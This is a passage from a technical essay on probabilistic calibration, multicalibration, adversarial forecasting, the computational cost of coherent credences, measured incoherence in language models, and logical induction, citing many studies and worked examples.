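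If calibration depends on foresight, how well a model can predict its own answers should indicate whether it is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems using three styles of answer. For each of the 15 combinations, they trained a small adapter to give the model's final answer immediately, with probabilities matching the answer frequencies in 50 of the model's own samples. For step-by-step answers, the adapter had to predict the result of the reasoning without writing it out.

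They then measured the KL divergence between the adapter's predictions and the model's actual answers on problems from outside the adapter's training data. Where the divergence was small, the original model was well calibrated. The divergence was large for the models that reasoned step by step and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences, and these were the combinations of model and answer style with large calibration errors.

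The test needs no answer key, so it could be useful for questions whose answers nobody has checked. But the evidence covers only one dataset and one family of models, and much of the correlation comes from the contrast between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning. The smallest model's sentences are more informative because they are direct answers, and the result for them suggests that a very small model may be unable to predict even a direct answer if it has to phrase it at length.

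The theory also covers only questions that resemble the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect a model to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The theory concerns only the probability of the most common answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers at once would require so many different remappings that the researchers don't expect a model to learn them.

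### Groups that a small model can't recognize

A model can be calibrated over all questions but badly miscalibrated on some of them. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of its answers to 1,000 chess questions and gets 700 right. Half of the questions are about openings, of which it gets 90% right, and half are about endgames, of which it gets 50% right. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is 20 percentage points too low on openings and 20 points too high on endgames.

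Remapping the model's confidence can't fix this, because the confidence is the same in both groups. The model has to recognize which group a question belongs to. If it does, its average Brier score on these questions falls from 0.21 to 0.17, entirely through better resolution. Calibration within smaller groups requires more knowledge, until each question is its own group and the model has to know every answer.

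*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a standard between these extremes, called multicalibration. A multicalibrated predictor is approximately calibrated within every group that some limited class of computations can identify. The motivation was fairness, since a lender could give everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Those predictions would be calibrated for the community but would harm the members who are likely to repay.

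They also showed that if a circuit of size s can recognize each group, every group makes up at least a share γ of the population, and the permitted error is α, then a circuit of size at most about s/(α⁴γ) can compute a multicalibrated predictor. Halving the permitted error raises this bound 16-fold. Finding such a predictor can be harder than running it, because finding it is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance on noisy data whenever a good rule exists.

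Large networks may get much of this from ordinary training. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, consider a network with the lowest Brier score possible for its size. If a small network of k nodes could identify a group on which the large one is miscalibrated, attaching it to the large network would correct the error and lower the score. This can happen only at sizes where k extra nodes substantially lower the best possible score, and there can't be many of those because the score can't fall below zero. For k = 100 and an error of 0.1, there are at most 10,200 such sizes, so a developer who picks a size from a range of many millions is unlikely to choose one.

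The result is even closer to resource rationality if the developer also penalizes each node. Suppose the penalty is 1/N per node, and the developer chooses the network that minimizes the Brier score plus the total penalty. Then there are no unlucky sizes, and the error on any group that k nodes can identify is at most roughly √(k/N). This is the same square root as before, because correcting the group's error adds about k/N to the penalty. If N is a million and k is 100, the limit is about 0.01.

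However, this measure multiplies the gap within a group by the group's share of all cases. A limit of 0.01 allows a gap of ten percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of cases, and any gap for a group that makes up 1%. A model penalized for its size can therefore be badly miscalibrated on groups that are rare or hard to recognize, because the corrections would reduce its loss too little to justify the added size. The real and fake ISBNs that share one score are groups of this kind.

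Both results assume that training finds the best network, and neither considers how much data training needs. The four datasets in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests were an easy case, because a model can easily distinguish a trivia question from an algebra problem.

Data can also be a limit. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) compares the number of examples needed for ordinary calibration and multicalibration. Ordinary calibration within an error of ε takes about 1/ε² examples, because a predictor can estimate the overall frequency and always predict that. Multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. For an error of 1%, that is about a million examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a fixed number of groups, 1/ε² is enough, because the predictor can estimate a separate frequency for every combination of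 groups.

### Forecasting against an adversary

So far, the questions have come from a stable source. Calibration is harder if the outcomes can depend on the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a chance of rain every day, and an adversary who controls the weather hears the forecast first. The adversary makes it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

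A forecaster can defeat the adversary by choosing among several forecasts at random, provided the adversary can't see which one is chosen. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes in the right way will become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather.

A forecaster can take a very long time to become calibrated. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains the classic estimate for yes-or-no outcomes with a forecaster who knows each day's true chance of rain and rounds it to one of m values. Rounding causes an error of up to 1/m. Over T days, the forecaster uses each value about T/m times, so luck adds another error of about √(m/T). With a million days and 100 values, both errors are about 1%. Using more values would increase the error from luck, and using fewer would increase the rounding error, so reaching an error of ε takes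 about 1/ε³ days. Researchers have since improved this very slightly for ordinary calibration. The 2026 paper proves that no such improvement is possible for multicalibration, even with only three groups, if the groups can depend on the forecasts.

For years, calibration looked intractable when there were many possible outcomes. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, considered a forecaster who predicts the moves of two players, each of whom makes the best response to the forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, they match the players' responses, which gives an approximate Nash equilibrium. This is a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain much by changing only their own. An efficient method of calibration would therefore also find these equilibria efficiently, and Hazan and Kakade thought it very unlikely that any method could do that.

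Yet Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, found a simple method that seems to do what they had ruled out. It keeps a small set of sub-forecasters, which report how often each outcome occurred over recent periods of different lengths. Each day, the method picks one of them at random.

The two results are compatible because they use "efficient" in different senses. Hazan and Kakade rule out a method whose total running time is polynomial in both the number of outcomes, d, and the required accuracy, 1/ε. Peng's method takes about d^(1/ε²) days, which is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but the exponent grows quickly as ε shrinks. Hazan and Kakade's result also applies to deterministic forecasters, under a weaker definition of calibration that such forecasters can meet, while Peng's forecaster is random. Peng proves that even a random forecaster needs at least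 about d^(log(1/ε)) days. As *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) notes, this means the number of days can't be polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) reduced the requirement to about d^(1/ε) days. The table shows the formulas' values for 1,000 outcomes, with all unknown constants set to 1 and logarithmic factors ignored. The older methods divide the possible forecasts into a grid.

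| Permitted error (ε) | Grid methods | Peng | Fishelson and Mohri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10^301 days | 10^12 | 10^6 |
| 0.1 | 10^1000 | 10^300 | 10^30 |
| 0.01 | 10^2000 | 10^30000 | 10^300 |

The new methods make rough calibration feasible, but high accuracy remains out of reach. These figures describe the worst case, in which an adversary picks the outcomes and the forecaster has to be right about the whole distribution. They therefore don't rule out calibration for a language model, even though it chooses among many thousands of tokens. Base models learn from text that doesn't react to their predictions, and Nakkiran and colleagues tested only the probability of the most common answer. Real outcomes may also have structure that makes calibration easier. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) proves much better rates when the true probabilities vary in only a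 few independent ways.

*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) proves that it is NP-hard to compute exactly how far a predictor is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one. This makes calibration harder for evaluators to measure, though they can feasibly approximate the distance to any fixed accuracy. It doesn't make calibration harder for a model to achieve.

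### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra's forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the weather. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) calls such a forecaster a charlatan, because it can pass a calibration test meant to identify experts. Peng's method is similar, since it only repeats recent frequencies. Forecaster A in the first section was ignorant too, but it knew how often the claims were true, which the charlatan doesn't know when it starts.

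Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, ask whether a forecaster with expertise can become calibrated without losing that expertise. The forecaster could use a procedure that guarantees calibration without any knowledge of the weather, but this would ignore everything the forecaster knows. Foster and Hart instead replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. If it rained on 40% of the earlier days with a forecast of 70%, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least as much as miscalibration had added to it, whatever the weather.

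The procedure takes almost no memory or computation. For forecasts in whole percentages, it stores only 202 numbers, which record how often it made each of the 101 possible forecasts and how often rain followed each one. But it needs feedback after every forecast. A deployed language model usually gets no feedback on whether its answer was right, and it can't keep a tally across conversations unless someone builds one for it.

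A forecaster can also be calibrated while withholding some of what it knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert who knows the true probabilities but wants to influence the listener for her own reasons. If the chance of rain is 80% on half of the days and 40% on the other half, she can say 60% every day and pass any calibration test. Her Brier score would rise from 0.20 to 0.24, but a listener who didn't know that 0.20 was possible would see nothing wrong.

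## What coherence costs and how incoherent models are

A forecaster who gets feedback can become calibrated by keeping a simple tally. Coherence is harder because each credence has to fit with the credences in all logically related claims, and checking this can take more computation than any reasoner has. Most of the incoherence that researchers have measured in language models involves only a few claims and can be detected with a short calculation, so this difficulty doesn't excuse it, though it might excuse some other incoherence.

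### Why coherence is hard to check

Suppose three coins lie under a cloth. Someone gives a credence of 0.8 to each of three claims: that the first and second coins show different faces, that the second and third do, and that the first and third do. Any two of these credences are coherent together. But at most two of the claims can be true at once, so coherent credences in all three can't add up to more than 2, and hers add up to 2.4. A bettor could sell her three tickets, each paying $1 if its claim is true, for $2.40 in total and would pay out at most $2.

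The obvious way to catch every conflict like this is to consider every combination of facts. Three coins have 8 combinations, but 100 coins have about 10³⁰. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) cites proofs from 1988 and 1991 that the general problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" here means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

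3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three terms, can all be true together. If a person is certain of every clause, her credences are coherent exactly when the clauses can all be true together, so a fast test for coherence would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Partial checks are feasible because, as Dragonevskiy points out, checking all groups of up to k claims takes polynomial time for any fixed k. A set of 1,000 claims has about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. Checking triples would expose the conflict about the coins that checking pairs would miss, but some conflicts appear only in larger groups.

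### Coherent models that are hard to use

Another approach is to derive every credence from one probability model, which guarantees coherence. A Bayesian network is a compact model of this kind. Each variable has arrows from the variables that directly influence it and a table of its probabilities given their values. Thirty yes-or-no variables have over a billion combinations of values, but if each variable has at most three direct influences, 240 numbers are enough to describe the distribution.

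The hard part is then inference, which means working out the probability of one variable from evidence about others. A network can represent any 3-SAT problem. Each variable becomes a fair coin, each clause becomes a node that is true if the coins satisfy it, and a chain of nodes records whether every clause so far is true. The last node has a probability above zero of being true exactly when some set of coin flips satisfies every clause. Inference is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. As Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha recount in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, Cooper proved this for exact inference in 1990, and Roth proved in 1996 that even approximate inference is NP-hard.

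Choosing a good action can also be computationally hard. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) considers people who know how a signal arises but have no table of its probabilities, such as an investor who understands how a company prepares its accounts. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fast method can always pick the best action, even when only two signals are possible. The exception is when one action is best whatever the truth. No fast method can guarantee even a nearly best action for every signal, but drawing random samples works for most signals if the number of possible signals is limited.

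These are all worst-case results, so they rule out a method that is fast on every problem but do not show how hard a typical problem is.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

NP-hardness also doesn't determine how slow the fastest algorithm must be. To estimate that, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero.

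In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2 to a power of roughly n log log n/√(log n), and this power grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The algorithms also count the solutions, which matters here because inference adds up the probabilities of many combinations and so is closer to counting solutions than to finding one.

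The inference results that lose their support concern treewidth, which is roughly the number of variables that a method has to consider together as it works through a network. A simple tree has treewidth 1. The standard method, junction-tree propagation, takes time proportional to the network's size but exponential in its treewidth. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag showed that if ETH held, no other method could do much better on arbitrary networks. If the running time were written as a power of the network's size, the exponent would have to grow about as fast as t/log t, where t is the treewidth. Kwisthout (2015) extended the argument to finding the most probable explanation of some evidence. Both conclusions may still be true, but these arguments no longer establish them.

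Chandrasekaran and colleagues' main result still holds. They showed that no family of networks with ever-growing treewidth allows fast inference, even if every variable is yes-or-no. Their proof assumes a slightly stronger version of P ≠ NP and a graph theory conjecture that Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved. Only the sharper versions of the result used ETH. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) instead proves, also without ETH, that inference is among the hardest problems in certain complexity classes.

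Researchers are already using other assumptions to re-establish many of the lost bounds. Brunner and colleagues use the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps but is consistent with the new algorithms. For the network described above, their method implies that exact inference on N nodes can't always finish in 2^(N^0.99) steps. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers several treewidth bounds for graph problems, such as colouring, from an assumption weaker than ETH.

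The new algorithms make no practical difference to inference. Majdoddin (2026) calculates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that algorithms built like Anthropic's can't beat older ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. Checking coherence is still NP-complete and inference is still NP-hard. Fast methods for both remain possible while P versus NP is open, but few experts expect them.

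### The largest guaranteed profit

For a small set of events, a computer can measure incoherence exactly. In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, defined a model's incoherence as the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. Then

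incoherence = the maximum over bets, with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the minimum over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

In their example, a model forecasts a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. Three of its probabilities conflict.

| The return will be | Stated probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | buy one-third of a ticket |
| from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | buy one-third of a ticket |
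| from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | sell one-third of a ticket |

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. The bettor buys the first two tickets for 0.2611 in total and sells the third for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor receives 1/3 from one of the bought tickets and pays out 1/3 on the sold one. Otherwise, no ticket pays. The bettor therefore keeps about 0.0111 whatever happens.

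This profit also equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent. Raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 gives coherent probabilities of 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. The correction would lower the average Brier score on the three events by 0.0111², or about 0.00012, whatever the return. Removing a small incoherence, like removing a small calibration error, improves a model's accuracy very little.

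### Fifteen models and 365,100 queries

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 100 combinations of stock and date. Each prompt listed the stock's last 60 daily returns. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and the models gave a probability for each event in a separate session. Including further experiments on one model, GPT-OSS-120B, they ran 365,100 queries.

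Average incoherence ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of nearly 100. To make Mistral's answers coherent, at least one of the 14 probabilities would typically have to change by about 20 percentage points. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The two spreads differ partly because the Brier score squares errors, so small errors add very little to it. Stock returns are also so hard to predict that no model could be much more accurate than the others. Still, ranking the models by Brier score alone would hide most of the difference in coherence.

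Incoherence rose when the questions had richer logical links. One test used eight events in every set and varied only how they were related. Each linked set contained an event and all the separate ways it could happen, so the probabilities of those ways had to add up to the event's probability. The dispersed sets contained no complete sum of this kind. Incoherence was higher in the linked sets by 0.0010 for questions about two stocks and by 0.0021 for questions about two days.

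Each linked set has one more equation for the answers to break, so a model that made errors of the same size on every question would also score worse on these sets. The worse scores therefore don't show that the linked questions were harder for the model. In a comparison that avoids this problem, GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent on the same 14 events about one stock when the prompt also included the returns of a second stock.

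Irrelevant details had the largest effect. The researchers added short notes from the person asking, and most of them significantly increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a remark that the person's gut feeling was "around 70%" and an expression of optimism about the stock. Notes that the person's phone battery was at 70% or that they had drunk coffee that morning also made the answers less coherent.

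The number 70% could have this effect through anchoring. Suppose a model's coherent answers for the four ranges add up to 1, and a note pulls each of them a tenth of the way towards 70%. They now add up to 0.9 + 4 × 0.07 = 1.18. Every answer has gone up, although the probabilities of the four ranges can't all go up together. The coffee can't work this way, since there is no number in it to anchor on.

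### The Bayesian Sampler

A pull towards a common value also explains a well-known pattern in people's probability judgements. In the Bayesian Sampler, the model mentioned earlier in connection with Laplace's formula, a person imagines N cases, counts the S cases in which the event happens, and reports

(S + β)/(N + 2β)

The number β represents a prior expectation that the probability is not extreme, and it pulls every answer towards 50%. Suppose N is 5 and β is 1, so she reports (S + 1)/7. If the event's underlying probability is θ, her average report is (5θ + 1)/7.

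If an event has a probability of 50% and can happen in two ways, with probabilities of 30% and 20%, her average reports are 50% for the whole and about 35.7% and 28.6% for the parts. The parts add up to about 64.3%, which exceeds the whole by 1/7. The excess is the same for any probabilities, because each average report is a fixed fraction of the probability plus 1/7, and adding the two parts counts that 1/7 twice. In general, the excess is β/(N + 2β).

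Other rules hold on average because the extra terms cancel. The reports for an event and its negation add up to (5θ + 1)/7 + (5(1 − θ) + 1)/7 = 1. The reports for P(A) + P(B) equal those for P(A and B) + P(A or B) because each side has two extra terms. But if three exclusive parts make up a whole, their reports add up to 2/7 more than the report for the whole. The theory therefore predicts which rules a person will break and by how much.

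The formula that causes this incoherence also makes the estimates more accurate. If all values of θ are equally likely in advance, (S + 1)/7 has an average squared error of 0.024, compared with 0.033 for the raw share S/5. The raw shares satisfy every rule on average, but someone with only five samples and one question to answer should still use (S + 1)/7, even though it makes her incoherent.

She could avoid the conflict if she knew the other questions were coming. She could use the same five samples for every question and apply the prior once, to the smallest separate outcomes, before adding anything up. Her answers would then be coherent with hardly any extra work.

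Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2, all now long out of date, show the same pattern of incoherence as people. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society. For each pair, they asked separately for the probabilities of A, B and combinations such as "A and B". They then added and subtracted the answers in eight ways that should each equal zero. The results were close to zero when equal numbers of terms were added and subtracted, too high when there was one extra added term, and higher still when there were two. Within each family, the larger model was more coherent. When the researchers repeated a question, answers near 50% varied more than answers near 0% or 100%, as expected if the models estimate probabilities by drawing samples.

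The Bayesian Sampler is not the only explanation for these results. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, predicts the same pattern. A respondent who answered 50% to every question would also produce it, except for the variation between repeated answers. The pattern mainly shows that something pulled the answers towards 50%.

Newer models fit the theory less well. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a model built specifically to output probabilities. They gave it 160 texts, each with exactly one of three labels, and asked for the probability of each label separately. Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. The sampler with N = 5 and β = 1 predicts nearly the same total, 8/7 or about 1.14. But it also predicts that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 on average, and Jev's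 added up to 1.054. The sums for individual pairs differed from 1 by an average of 0.064.

The sampler also predicts far too much variation between repeated answers. With five samples, answers about a 50% event would have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Jev's incoherence was about five times what the variation in its answers could account for, and GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions. A model could avoid this variation by always reusing the same few samples, but then its answers would give no evidence that it had sampled.

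### Does limited computation explain it?

Some of Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest that it does. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence rose sharply when the prompt told it to count how many past returns fell into each range and start from the resulting shares, but fell when the prompt supplied the counts. Both prompts rely on the same information, but the first leaves the counting to the model.

The strongest evidence against comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, which tests the law of total probability:

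P(X) = the sum over z of P(z) × P(X given z)

In one problem, several news sources give conflicting reports about whether a textile plant will close. One of them, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. Given the prompt, the correct probability that it is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%.

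In October 2026, Potash asked seven frontier models for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer with the one implied by the others. He measured the gap in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for a probability near 50%. He also asked some questions in three wordings. If the gap varies around zero across wordings, the model's answers are unstable, and averaging would help. If it stays away from zero, the judgements themselves conflict. The table's persistent gap is an estimate of this conflict.

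| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

(The persistent gap comes from a subset of the questions and gives large gaps more weight, so it can exceed the average.)

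The two most coherent models reasoned the least. Models from different developers differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that led to more reasoning produced neither more nor less coherent answers in any of the seven models. Direct answers tended to be higher than the implied ones for Haiku and DeepSeek but lower for Gemini, so a single shortcut common to all the models is unlikely to have caused the errors.

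Difficulty did affect the gaps, which nearly vanished when the problem was a plain calculation with every number given. They were largest when the evidence was in words and the claim combined several parts, reaching 0.80 for Haiku. This fits some kind of limit, but longer reasoning didn't relax it. That finding is tentative, because nobody forced a model to reason for longer on the same question, and differences between wordings may be too small to matter. All seven models also did some reasoning, so finding no gain from more of it is compatible with the large gain that Filbry and colleagues saw on their proteins when reasoning was switched on.

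A large gap is a useful warning of error, whatever its cause. Within every model, answers with larger gaps were further from the truth, and those with gaps above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with gaps below 0.1. Some of this is unavoidable, since two answers that disagree can't both be right. A user can measure the gap without knowing the truth, but can't tell from it which answer to trust. The implied answer was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, while the direct answer was usually closer for Haiku.

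Other evidence suggests that the models have enough computation but use it on one question at a time. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into a single prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared, and this took one query instead of 14. A model that sees only one of the questions would have to generate the others itself to get the same benefit, and ordinary training doesn't clearly reward this.

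Dragonevskiy shows that training on text can reward incoherence. Suppose half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write 80% of the formal texts on the subject, and those who deny it write 80% of the informal ones. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim 80% if the question is formal and 20% if it is informal. If the model traded bets at these probabilities, a bettor could buy a $1 ticket on the claim for 20 cents, sell it back for 80 cents and keep the difference. Unlimited memory and computation would not help, because this model already has the lowest possible log loss. Its answers are correct as predictions of text, since style is evidence about the author, and are incoherent only if read as credences in the claim itself.

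He then tried adding the bettor's guaranteed profit to the training penalty. The bettor could bet only on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two question formats. In the first version, half of the runs collapsed into coherent but uninformative answers. Some models answered 50% to everything, and others gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Adding a Brier penalty on claims with known answers mostly prevented these collapses.

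A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with both penalties had a median incoherence of 0.0015 on negations, compared with 0.28 for a version trained only to answer factual questions. Average incoherence between formats fell from 0.12 to 0.04, and accuracy on new facts was about the same, at 85% and 83%. In a separate test, the Brier penalty alone produced some of the improvement on negations but none of it between formats. Training was less stable at 7 billion parameters, where one run in four lost its accuracy on facts.

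Both versions are the same size and use the same amount of computation per answer, so limits on size and computation did not force the original model to contradict itself on such simple pairs. As with overreaction to evidence, training with a suitable penalty removed most of the error.

### When nobody can afford to find the bets

Suppose a person gives a credence of 99.99% to each of 1,000 complicated claims that, unknown to her, can't all be true. At least one of them must be false, but her probabilities of falsehood add up to only 0.1. For a total of 10 cents, a bettor could buy a ticket from her on each claim that pays $1 if the claim is false, and he would collect at least $1. But he can't be sure of a profit unless he knows that the claims conflict, and finding that out may take more computation than either of them has.

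The usual argument that she is irrational is that her credences expose her to a guaranteed loss, but no bettor can knowingly inflict it. The argument from accuracy doesn't depend on a bettor. Some coherent credences would have a lower squared error than hers however the facts turned out, but she can't find them without discovering the conflict herself. These arguments show only that her credences fall short of a standard that nobody could meet in every case. They don't show that she is irrational, if "irrational" means that she should have done better with what she had.

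A more reasonable standard would count incoherence as a failure only if a bettor with limited resources could exploit it. Dragonevskiy's limited groups of bets are one version. Logical induction, which allows bettors any strategy that runs in polynomial time, is a far more ambitious one. The person with 1,000 claims might meet this standard, but the person with the three coins would not, because anyone can list eight combinations.

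By this standard, most of the incoherence in language models is a failure. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, the probabilities of any three of the four ranges determine those of all 14 events, and an ordinary computer finds the best bets immediately. In Li and colleagues' study, the general-purpose model Qwen3.8-27B rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs when the researchers read its probabilities from the network's first output token. The two statements in each pair differ only by the word "not", so computational complexity does not excuse rejecting both. The average error on the same pairs was less than half as large when the model wrote out its probabilities.

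The harm doesn't require an opponent either. Suppose a company forwards a case to a human reviewer if a model gives at least 50% to "the claim is supported". If the model gives less than 50% to both this statement and its negation, whether the reviewer sees the case depends on which of the two the programmer wrote.

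## Uncertainty about logic and mathematics

Probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about claims that thinking alone could settle. Logical induction addresses this old problem by judging credences on the bets that a limited bettor could find.

### Logical omniscience

Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then it is impossible for 1 + 1 to equal 2 and the digit to be something else, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7". Coherence requires at least as much credence in a conclusion as in a claim that implies it. *Logical Induction* points out that a coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to "the digit is not a 7", so her credence in a 7 must be 0. Either way, a credence of 10% is incoherent, although it seems sensible for someone without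 a computer.

Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience. The betting argument for coherence leads to it too. If the digit is a 7, someone who has looked it up can buy a ticket worth $1 from the reasoner for 10 cents. The reasoner then loses 90 cents in every possible case, which makes the bet a Dutch book. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) repeats an objection by the philosopher Ellery Eells that this standard is implausibly strong, because the bettor only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

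### Good, Hacking and Gaifman

Three earlier proposals keep most of probability theory and relax one part of it. Suppose a person has checked that 391 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and is 60% confident that it is prime, although it equals 17 × 23.

In 1950, I. J. Good proposed a weaker requirement, under which two logically equivalent claims need the same credence only once the person has proved that they are equivalent. On this view, her 60% is acceptable until she finds the factor 17.

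Hacking's 1967 proposal changes which cases count as possible. In the standard theory, a case is possible if it contains no contradiction. For Hacking, a case is possible for a person if she doesn't know that it is false, and she need not know everything that follows from what she knows. If she doesn't know that 391 is composite, it is possible for her that 391 is prime, so a bet that it is prime is not a sure loss from her point of view.

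In work published in 2004, the logician Haim Gaifman instead assigned probabilities only to a limited set of sentences. A person's probabilities then have to respect only the implications she can derive within that set. If the set covers divisibility only by 2, 3 and 5, nothing in it rules out that 391, which is 17 × 23, is prime.

These relaxations allow the 60% credence, but on their own they would equally allow 99% or 2%. A theory of logical uncertainty should also give some reason to prefer one credence to another before there is a proof.

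### Prices, theorems and traders

*Logical Induction* supplies such a reason by keeping the Dutch book and limiting the bettors. It has four parts:

1. **Prices.** Each day, the reasoner publishes credences in claims written in a formal language. A credence of 0.3 is a price of 30 cents, at which anyone may buy or sell a share that pays $1 if the claim is true.
2. **A slow stream of theorems.** A separate program publishes more and more proved theorems. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.
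3. **Traders.** A trader is a program that looks at the prices each day and places orders. Its running time on day n can grow no faster than a fixed power of n.
4. **The criterion.** No such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

The last part needs a way to value shares in claims that nobody has settled. On each day, claims can be labelled true or false in any way that fits the theorems published so far and the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Under each labelling, the trader's cash and shares have a total value. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and labellings, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

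Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 by then. From that day on, every purchase brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from claims that are never settled. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the stream contains the theorem "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves either claim on its own.

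*Logical Induction* proves that, for any stream of theorems, some algorithm meets the criterion. The proof requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that would buy a claim at one price and sell it at another does neither at some price in between. Each day, the algorithm adds more traders to a single combined trader and chooses prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

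### Why the price of a 7 approaches 10%

A trader with polynomial time can compute the nth digit of pi by day n, so the example needs digits that become remote more quickly. Let the claim for day n be that digit number 10ⁿ is a 7. This claim is easy to write down, but computing the digit from scratch takes at least about ten times as long each day by the usual methods. (*Logical Induction* uses digits that become remote far faster still.)

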